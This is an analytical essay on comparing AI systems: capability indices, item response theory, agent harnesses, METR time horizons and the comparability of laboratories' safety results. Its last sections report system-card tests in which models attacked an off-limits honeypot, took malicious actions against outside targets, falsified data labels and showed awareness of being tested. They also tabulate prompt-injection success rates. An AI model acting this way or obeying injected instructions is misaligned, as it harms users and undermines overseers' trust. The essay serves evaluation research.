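| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to the Epoch Brief of 11 November, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. By the formula, models at 169 and 174 would score about 87% and 91% on WeirdML, but 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separated the 2025 models better than WeirdML did, but the leading models would now score too close to 100% on it for it to help rank them.

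### How well has the index been checked?

Ho and colleagues tested the method behind the index on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers helped write the paper, which places the company's own models on the scale.

Several of the checks tested stability. When Ho and colleagues randomly dropped benchmarks 100 times, their median estimate of frontier progress was 0.54 units a year (in the paper's original units, not ECI points), almost the same as the 0.55 they got from all the data. Changing the benchmark that fixes the zero point made little difference. Including models with fewer benchmark results produced more outliers, which is a good reason for Epoch to require at least four results per model.

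Ho and colleagues also compared the abilities with a separate measure, METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and used it to predict the rest. The abilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while a typical single benchmark explained 62%.

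This is good evidence that the index can distinguish generations of models, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish rivals released in the same month. Newer models are better at almost everything, and Epoch AI itself warns that this leads to higher correlations for benchmarks covering long periods.

The size of a gap on the scale is harder to interpret than the order of the models. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. The Rosetta Stone paper partly supports this objection. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted about equally well, so the data could not show which shape was right. Their method also rated the step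 from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as considerably larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive.

Differences in test setup also remain in the data, because the outside results Epoch collected generally did not use the same harness for every model. When a model had scores from several setups, Ho and colleagues took the highest, which favours models tested in more setups.

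### How much of an agent's ability belongs to its model?

An observer who wants to compare the language models inside coding agents has to separate each model's ability from its harness's. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this by adding a term to the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = model ability + harness ability − task difficulty

This also helps connect leaderboards, because the same agent rarely appears on two of them but the same model or harness often does.

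A model's ability can be separated from its harness's only if models and harnesses appear in different combinations. Suppose a developer runs its model only in its own harness, and nobody else uses either. We can estimate the sum of the two abilities from its results, say 2.0, but we can't tell whether the model is strong and the harness weak or the other way around.

Bulut found that this problem is common in 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, which contain 83,000 task results. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses had run only one model. He fitted a statistical model like Ge's with an extra term for each pair of model and harness, then calculated how much each part contributed to the variation in ability. He repeated this on the subset of runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness ran at least two models. He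 also analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard asks for five attempts at each task.

| Runs | Model | Harness | Particular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 that cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 that cross | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The 38% for harnesses in the first row is hard to trust because, for most of those runs, the statistical method's starting assumptions determined the split. The 81% is better founded but imprecise, with a 95% interval of 54% to 93%, because it comes from only ten models and ten harnesses. The Terminal-Bench result is the strongest of the four because more than half of its models had run in several harnesses, and the interval for the model's share across all runs is 82% to 93%.

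A factor that explains a small share of the variation can still make a large difference in score. On Terminal-Bench, a harness one standard deviation better than average would raise an agent from 50% to about 61%. The shares also depend on which systems are in the data. If all the models were about equally good, the harness would account for most of the variation even if its effect on scores were unchanged.

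### Do model and harness abilities simply add up?

Ge and colleagues concluded that the effects of model and harness add together, so no separate term is needed for each pair. They hid the results for some combinations of model and harness and predicted them from the other runs. They measured accuracy as the chance that a success had been given a higher predicted probability of success than a failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, their additive statistical model scored 0.930, close to the 0.949 of one that had seen the hidden results.

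Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. They concluded that no fixed correction for the harness could recover a ranking of the models from the results they examined. They compared nine cases in which two models had both run in the same two harnesses. In six of them, the gap between the harnesses differed significantly between the two models. The company EPAM's harness did better than one called Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but worse with GPT-4o, a swing of 15 percentage points.

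Part of this disagreement comes from the scale. Liu and colleagues compared numbers of solved tasks, while Ge and colleagues added abilities in log-odds. A harness that adds one unit of log-odds raises a 50% score by 23 points but a 90% score by only 6, so the gap between two harnesses can change from model to model even if abilities add up in log-odds. That could explain some of the six cases, but not a reversal like the one between EPAM's harness and Agentless, because if abilities added up, the better harness would be better for every model.

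Bulut's results show how both papers can be largely right. The term for each model-harness pair was clearly needed on both benchmarks, so abilities don't add up exactly, but it accounted for only 4% to 5% of the variation where models and harnesses cross. An effect that small would barely change Ge's accuracy measure, since predicting each task's average success rate already reached 0.852. The pair term also includes differences unrelated to how well a model suits a harness. Three submissions that all paired EPAM's harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, probably in part because the harness had changed between them.

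The method is more useful to an observer if it can predict how a model will score with a harness that nobody has run it with. In a test of this on SWE-bench Verified, Bulut's predictions for 36 combinations were wrong by 7.4 percentage points on average. Averaging the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so estimating the harness's ability did not improve the predictions. On Terminal-Bench it helped slightly, reducing the error from 4.9 points to 4.1. These errors are larger than many of the score gaps that developers announce.

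Estimates of model ability predicted results well in a harness that was not used to make them. Terminal-Bench ran many models in one standard harness, Terminus 2. Bulut left those runs out, estimated each model's ability from its runs in other harnesses, and compared the estimates with the models' results in Terminus 2. The correlation across 25 models was 0.95.

Public data can also contain serious errors. Bulut removed two SWE-bench runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores. One run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. Keeping both runs would have made the variation due to particular pairs more than five times as large.

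### One ability or several?

Both the ECI and the additive model give each system a single number for ability. This is reasonable if systems that are good at one kind of task are also good at others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general dimension dominates the scores on 39 benchmarks. The next most important dimension, "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models.

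A comparison can be wrong if the tests require different abilities and the linking model is weaker in one of them. Suppose X tests coding, Y tests vision, and C is a Claude-like model whose vision is 0.5 units worse than its coding. C's low score on Y is then partly due to its weaker vision rather than the test's difficulty. Y is 0.5 units easier than the calculation assumed, so B's lead of 0.41 becomes a deficit of 0.09. Using several linking models from different developers reduces this risk because they are less likely to share the same weakness.

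The *multidimensional* version of item response theory gives each system several abilities and each task a weight for each ability. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 language models on 109,564 questions. They predicted scores on unseen tasks better with several abilities than with one, although they kept a general ability that applied to every question.

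A single number works much worse for safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models across eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model could look safer or less safe depending on which kind of request its developer had tested.

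Estimating several abilities takes more data than developers usually publish. Krumdick and colleagues had an answer from every model to every question. A recent extension of the ECI to four abilities (abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-and-answer tests) had only 6% of the possible scores. It predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version, but repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions. One was that new releases in a family of models tend to improve on earlier ones. That is usually true, but it raises the estimate for a new model because of its family, before the model has taken any tests.

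### Tests that favour one developer

Even among tests of the same ability, some may favor one developer's models. Psychologists call this *differential item functioning*, where test takers of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly because they belong to different groups. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which may be an example, though it may also reflect a real strength in coding.

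The fewer tests a system has taken, the more one favourable test raises its estimate. Suppose a model has four scores near 50%, on benchmarks with an ECI slope of 0.1, and one of those benchmarks favours it by 0.8 log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 69%. Its estimate rises by about 0.2 log-odds, or 2 ECI points. With 20 benchmarks, the same advantage would add only 0.4 points.

Contamination has a similar effect. Suppose B had memorised the answers to a fifth of Y's tasks and could solve half of the rest. It would still score 60%, but its ability would equal A's. If C had instead memorised a fifth of X, X would look easier than it is, and correcting for this would put A ahead by 0.1. Contamination therefore matters in the linking models as well as in the systems being compared.

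Item response theory offers one way to look for leaks. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, explains that a change in an exam question's estimated difficulty may be a sign that the question has leaked. The same check could work for AI benchmarks if a few tasks suddenly became easier relative to the rest. It would miss a leak of the whole benchmark, which would look like a general rise in ability.

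Liu and colleagues checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination in a different way. They reasoned that if contamination were important, the best agents should do better on older tasks, which have been public for longer. They found no detectable relationship between a task's age and how often the top ten agents solved it. This is weak evidence against contamination, because all the tasks may have been public long enough for models to train on them, as OpenAI's check suggested.

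### Few test takers

Exam boards can estimate a question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of students, but AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and only a few dozen models. Slope estimates are especially unreliable with so few models. If every model above some ability level succeeds at a task and every model below it fails, the best-fitting slope is infinite.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their models into two halves and estimating the slopes separately in each. They picked the 25 tasks with the steepest slopes in the first half and checked them in the second. On the AdvBench benchmark, these tasks kept only 28% of their estimated slope. Adding a mild assumption that extreme slopes are unlikely raised the figure to 68%. The researchers had up to 192 models, more than most benchmarks do, so an observer with only 30 models should be very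 cautious about any ranking that depends on slopes.

The Rasch model needs less data because it has no slopes to estimate. Bulut used his extended Rasch model to simulate leaderboards with 15 models and 6 harnesses. The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true values, and the estimated agent abilities correlated at 0.99 with theirs. The simulation shows that the method works with few test takers if its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for real agents.

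A common scale also can't separate systems that the tests fail to separate. On the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that Liu and colleagues studied, the top two agents had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten had all solved the same 285 tasks, and none of them had solved another 51, which left 164 that could show any difference between them. Among the top 30, no agent differed significantly from the one ranked just below it. The tasks that could not separate the top ten had steeper slopes on average than the other 164, because they distinguished the agents of 2023 from those of 2025 very well.

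### Results that are missing because they were bad

Item response theory handles missing data well if the gaps are unrelated to how well the system would have done, or depend only on the difficulty of the test. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several skills, gives an example of harmless gaps. Technical faults cut off or emptied 2.3% of the answers from GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. Counting these answers as failures put the model's average at that setting below its average at the next setting down, while treating them as missing put it above. Treating them as missing is right if the server was at fault. If an agent ran out of time because it was slow, treating the task as missing would hide a real failure.

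Missing results are much more harmful if developers left them out because they were disappointing. Suppose a system with an ability of 0.5 took four tests whose difficulties are known from other models. Like most real systems, it does somewhat better than its ability predicts on some tests and somewhat worse on others.

| Test | Difficulty | Score predicted for an ability of 0.5 | Actual score | Ability implied by the score |
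|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 82% | 71% | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 62% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 38% | 43% | 0.7 |

The average of the last column is 0.5, so a developer that publishes everything gets the correct estimate. One that publishes only its two highest scores, from tests 1 and 2, also gets 0.5 in this case, because the method accounts for these tests being easier. But if it publishes only tests 2 and 4, where it beats an equally able rival that gets exactly the predicted scores, its estimated ability rises to 0.9. Its published scores average 59%, close to the 58.5% average for all four tests, so the scores themselves don't look suspicious.

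The error of 0.4 is as large as B's lead over A. On the ECI scale it would equal 2 to 5 points, depending on the slopes of the benchmarks, compared with a gap of 5 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The scatter in the example is realistic, because actual scores in the fit by Ho and colleagues typically differed from predicted scores by about 10 percentage points, which is 0.4 log-odds for a score near 50%.

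Selective reporting can also harm other developers. If most developers publish a score on a test only when they do well on it, the test will look easier than it is, which will make an honest developer's ordinary score look worse than it should.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report. To reduce the effect, it also runs models itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not the model did well. In the example, adding an outsider's results on tests 1 and 3 would bring the estimate back to 0.5. This works less well for agents, which outsiders have tested less.

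Simulations offer encouraging but limited evidence that the methods can handle missing results. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) created artificial results in four fields, including self-driving cars, and item response theory recovered the correct order of difficulty in all of them. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulated data with results missing because models had failed in a particular field or refused to answer, and its new method still estimated abilities accurately. Neither paper shows that a method can correct for bad scores a developer has hidden when nobody knows how the developer decided what to hide.

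*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to estimate that decision from a large collection of published machine-learning results. It used a standard method from economics that jointly models the score a system would get and whether its developers would report it. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated link between the two reached its mathematical limit, a sign that the data could not determine it. Of the other estimates, one suggested that researchers strongly preferred to report good results on an image test, and another suggested the reverse for machine translation.

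The method is reliable only if something affects whether a score is reported but not how good the score is. The paper suggests conference page limits, which force researchers to leave out results, and dataset release dates. A company's launch announcement has no page limit, so observers would need to find something else that excludes good and bad scores equally often.

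## Can task difficulty be measured when no two systems share a test?

Item response theory can compare two systems only if other systems link their tests. Without a link, an observer needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the systems being compared, just as human drivers' crash rates can measure the difficulty of roads. For AI tasks, the candidates are the time people need to complete a task, ratings of the abilities it demands, and simple features such as the software project it comes from. The time people need has the best supporting evidence, but when developers use separate tasks, it can reveal only large differences between their systems, and mainly in software work.

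### Human working time

METR's time horizons measure an AI agent by how long its tasks take a skilled person, not by how long the agent itself works, which is usually much less. At its *50% time horizon*, an agent succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate it with a formula much like those of item response theory, except that human time takes the place of a difficulty learned from the systems' results:

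log-odds of success = slope × (log₂ of horizon − log₂ of human time)

They run the agent several times on each task, fit this curve to its successes and failures, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The slope on METR's tasks is about 0.6, so an agent that solves 50% of one-hour tasks would solve about 35% of two-hour ones. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

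The original 170 tasks ranged from picking out a shell script among four files, which takes a person three seconds, to programming projects of many hours. METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. The work took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours.

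METR could not time people on every task, so experts estimated 29% of the human times in the larger, 228-task suite it introduced in January 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Measured times are rarest among the longest tasks, and METR (2026) had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

### Comparing two developers by time horizon

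Suppose developers F and G have tested their agents on separate programming tasks, and each has timed skilled people on its own set. For simplicity, all of F's tasks take people 15 minutes and all of G's take two hours.

| | Developer F | Developer G |
|---|---|---|
| Human time per task | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Reported success rate | 80% | 45% |
| Horizon, if the slope is 0.6 | 74 minutes | 95 minutes |
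| Predicted success on one-hour tasks | 55% | 60% |

G's agent comes out slightly ahead, although its published score is 35 points lower. An outsider needs only the overall scores and the human times to make this calculation. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used the same shortcut for benchmarks with only an overall score published. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

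The result depends on the assumed slope. F's horizon is five times as long as any task in its test, so the calculation extrapolates. With a slope of 0.4, F's horizon would be 166 minutes and G's 85. F leads whenever the slope is below about 0.53, which is too close to the assumed 0.6 to justify ranking the two agents on these numbers. If each developer's tasks varied in length, the observer could estimate the slope instead of assuming it.

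### What would bias the comparison

If the human times are off by some factor, the horizon is off by the same factor, and G's lead is only 28%. Timing different people can change the results by far more than that. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it, and that the agents' success fitted the contractors' times better. If F had timed its own engineers while G had hired contractors, retiming F's tasks with contractors might turn a 15-minute task into a 75-minute one, and F's horizon would then exceed six hours.

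METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes a task that most people fail look shorter than it should. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If G counted failures and F did not, that difference alone could explain G's lead.

Such errors distort comparisons less on a shared set of tasks because they affect every agent. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI models, so an easy selection raises all the horizons together. When developers use separate tasks, an easy selection raises only one developer's horizons. METR (2026) put the usual margin of error for one model at about a factor of two in either direction. Two independent errors of that size combine to a factor of about 2.7, so F's and G's horizons would have to differ by more than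 that to rule out luck in the choice of tasks.

Developers can also choose tasks that take people a long time but suit machines. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, which METR would treat as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. A developer that called the whole set a thousand-hour task could report an absurdly long time horizon.

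Finally, the two sets of tasks must involve the same kind of work. METR's comparison of domains found that leading models in early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, science questions and contest mathematics. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter. If F tested programming and G tested web browsing, G could have the better agent and still report a horizon of two minutes.

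### The state of the method in 2026

METR's tasks became too easy for the best models during 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early March, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

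In November, METR published a new analysis, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the analysis added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Two developers' time horizons could therefore differ because one included more tasks requiring judgement, even if both called their tasks AI research.

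Timing people on tasks that take days is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead estimates difficulty from AI models' results and converts it into human time. This could fill gaps in a public benchmark, but it can't help with two unlinked tests because it relies on other models' results on the tasks.

### Rating what a task demands

A task's length doesn't show why it is hard. ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead rates each task on 18 scales, covering demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. A language model assigns the ratings using written descriptions of each level, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. Zhou and colleagues then build a profile of each AI model's abilities, where its ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To predict whether the AI model will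 succeed on a new task, they enter the task's ratings into a statistical model trained on the AI model's earlier results.

Krumdick and colleagues list 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in the dataset. Predictions for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model were right about 88% of the time. That figure should be compared with each model's own success rate, because always predicting success for a model that answers 75% of questions correctly would be right 75% of the time. The ratings most clearly outperformed predictors that worked directly from the question text when the tasks and benchmarks were absent from the training data. This test is harder and more relevant here, since an observer wants to predict how F's agent would do on G's tasks.

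To compare the two developers' agents, the observer would have one language model rate both sets of tasks, estimate a profile for each agent, and predict both agents' success on a common mix of tasks. Neither agent would have to take the other's test, but the levels of demand in the tasks would still have to overlap. If F's tasks never demanded more than level 2 knowledge of chemistry, the observer could not tell from F's results how its agent would handle level 4.

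The ratings could also miss an important demand. ADeLe's data come from questions that a model answers in text, whereas a coding agent may fail after three hours because it has lost track of its own changes. The method needs a separate check on long agent tasks before anyone uses it to rank coding agents.

With a shared dataset and abilities learned from results instead of ratings, Krumdick and colleagues predicted a new model's scores on 112 unseen tasks from its answers to only 16 questions. The average error was less than 7 percentage points. But other models had already answered the questions in those tasks, and such answers are missing when developers keep their tests separate.

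### Simple features of the task

Predicting difficulty from facts that anyone can look up would take much less work. Bulut found that one such fact, the software project a task came from, explained only 7% of the variation in difficulty on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents. Tasks from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, were clearly easier than those from the baseline project, an astronomy library called astropy, but the other projects differed from the baseline less clearly. He included the size of the code change only in simulations, where he set its effect himself, so those results don't show how much size matters in real tasks.

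Human time predicted models' success much better in METR's original study, where it explained about 80% of the variation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, while SWE-bench Verified has no tasks that take only a few seconds. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would distinguish METR's shortest tasks from its longest.

Price is another easily available feature, but on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 completed it. Kwa and colleagues had more success with "messiness", which they scored on 16 features, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks that take people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones, so a developer with tidy tasks would seem to have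 a better agent than a rival with messy tasks of the same length.

A weak predictor of difficulty can be good enough if developers pick tasks at random within each category. If the differences in difficulty it leaves unexplained have a standard deviation of 1.5 log-odds, the average difficulty of two random sets of 100 tasks would typically differ by about 0.2 log-odds, which changes the success rate by roughly 4 percentage points. But if one developer picks the tasks its agent finds easiest, the unexplained differences don't average out, and a larger test won't help.

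### Hard for people, easy for machines

The main objection to measuring difficulty by human time is that people and machines find different things hard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points to simple problems of spatial reasoning and intuitive physics that AI models fail to solve, and to work that AI models do quickly but that would take people an extremely long time.

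METR's own data partly support the objection. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so tasks that take humans a similar time varied widely in difficulty for GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

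Outside software, how long a task takes people can be almost unrelated to how often AI models do it acceptably. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI models' output on more than 6,000 kinds of office and other text-based work. When a task took people ten times as long, the share of acceptable answers fell by only 6.6 percentage points. In about half of the job families, the relationship was not significant.

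Horizons become meaningless when the slope is this flat. If one agent succeeds on 50% of tasks and another on 55%, the second agent's horizon is 1.3 times as long with METR's slope of 0.6, but 5.5 times as long with the slope of about 0.08 per doubling that Mertens and colleagues found. METR leaves out benchmarks on which most models have slopes below 0.25. Some of the flatness probably comes from measurement, because workers estimated the durations instead of timing anyone. Random errors in those estimates would hide part of any real relationship.

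However, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures, using a more flexible link between human time and difficulty than METR's straight line. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so the straight-line assumption had hardly distorted METR's overall results. But all the models had attempted tasks from the same suite, so the agreement doesn't show that human time can correct for a difference between two suites.

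### Does the measure treat every system alike?

Defenders of using human time to measure difficulty can reply that the same tasks don't have to be hard for people and machines. Human time only has to predict success equally well for each system being compared. If every AI model succeeds about as often on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, an observer can replace the straight line in METR's formula with a curve that is flat in that range. Nguyen and Fithian did this, and their predictions for held-out tasks improved, mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

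An observer can test the reply by running several developers' systems on one public set of tasks with known human times. The observer fits the curve relating success to human time on some of the tasks, then predicts each system's success on the rest. If one system beat its predictions by 8 points on web tasks while a rival fell 3 points short, using human time to measure difficulty would bias a comparison of the two on web tasks by 11 points. The systems need to share a test only for this check. The observer could then apply the curve to their separate tests.

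Results on software tasks are encouraging so far. On 11 of Nguyen and Fithian's 12 measures, a single slope for all 26 models predicted held-out results better than a separate slope for each. Separate slopes are noisier, so the models' true slopes could still differ modestly. Mertens and colleagues found nearly identical slopes for older and newer models, but steeper slopes for large models than for small ones (0.32 against 0.23 per tenfold increase in task length). Ignoring that difference would bias a comparison by only about 2 points, even if one developer's tasks were ten times as long as the other's.

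The observer must also check whether tasks that take humans the same time are equally hard in both developers' sets. One way is to run a third system on samples from both sets and compare its success rates on tasks of the same length. With 100 tasks of a given length from each developer, this check has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 20 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gap with the same probability would take about 1,600 tasks from each.

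A system that has attempted both sets of tasks also links them, so an observer with that much access could use item response theory and might not need human times. Human times are most useful to an outsider when developers publish them but keep the tasks private, though the outsider must then trust that both developers timed similar people in the same way.

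## How do laboratories' safety claims compare when each tests its own model?

Safety results are even harder to compare than capability scores. AI laboratories often test their models with private prompts and use another of their own models to grade the answers. They publish the results in *system cards*, reports that accompany new models. Two cards may both give a rate for "prompt injection" or "deception", but the figures usually measure different things. Tests that give every company's models the same scenarios have found large differences between them, although models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

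### Why a low failure rate is hard to interpret

A low failure rate may mean that a model is safe or that the test is weak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of whether the model attacks computers outside its assignment. In the first, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, a *honeypot*, in a surrounding system that was off limits. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated exercises where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out. A reader who saw only the first test would have a much better impression of Astra.

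Serious failures are also rare, so a test needs many runs to find them. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. By the same rule, the second result puts the rate below about 0.015%, but only for that task with that explanation.

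When failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can matter more than the model's behaviour:

reported rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose two models each fail in 0.1% of runs. One developer's grader catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good runs, so the developer reports a failure rate of 0.18%. The other developer's grader flags no good runs but catches only half of the failures, so that developer reports 0.05%. The first model's reported failure rate is more than three times the second's, although both models fail equally often.

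The choice of prompts can also make a new model look safer than an old one when it isn't. OpenAI generated its standard jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, by having other models attack its earlier ones, and it acknowledges that this lowers the earlier models' scores. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and both fail on 50 of the same ones. If a test uses only the 100 prompts the old model failed on, the old model fails every time and the new one fails half the time, even though they are equally safe. A rival company's model would get the same undeserved advantage on that test.

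### Prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent steal data or spend money. OpenAI and Anthropic publish success rates for these attacks. The table takes its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 system card, and its figures for Claude Fable 5 from a summary of the June card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). For Google, it uses an outside test by the security start-up Gray Swan, as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

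| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | average for a single query | not specified | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 15 per scenario | on | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | not specified | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | attacks on coding | 200 | off | 0% |
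| Claude Opus 4.6 | attacks through a graphical interface | 1 | off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | the same | 200 | off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | the same | 200 | on | 57.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | not specified | 2.3% |

Attack success rates for Opus 4.6 alone range from 0% to 78.6%, so the setting and number of attempts can matter more than which company built the model. Anthropic could truthfully report that no attacks succeeded in one setting, even though the model was highly vulnerable in another.

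Rates for different numbers of attempts are hard to convert. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

By this formula, OpenAI's 0.21% per query would become 3% after 15 attempts and 34% after 200. But the formula fails for Opus 4.6. A 17.8% chance per attempt should make success almost certain well before the 200th attempt, but 21.4% of the attacks still had not succeeded by then. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. An observer therefore needs results for the same number of attempts, or for each scenario separately.

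The meaning of Fable 5's 0.41% depends heavily on the denominator. If 0.41% of single attempts succeed, the formula gives an attacker a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If an attacker can break 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts, Fable 5 is extremely robust in coding.

Astra also improved much more on OpenAI's own test than on Gray Swan's. In OpenAI's test, the attack success rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The different numbers of attempts explain little of this gap. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red for its internal test. Gray Swan's attacks may also be harder, since people wrote them in competitions to break models.

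Two results on Gray Swan's tests are not always comparable, because Gray Swan updates them. OpenAI's September system card used attacks from competitions held up to April 2026, while Gray Swan's list of changes for December mentions version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% and Astra's 8.5% therefore do not show that Gemini 4 Argon resists attacks better. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark, but such a record can refer to an older version of the benchmark. Developers also change their own tests. Anthropic, for example, measured Claude Sonnet 5's improvement in prompt-injection robustness partly on a new benchmark.

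### Which safeguards were on?

Some tests examine a model alone, while others examine the product with its added protections. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. A misuse test could therefore produce very different results for the two products.

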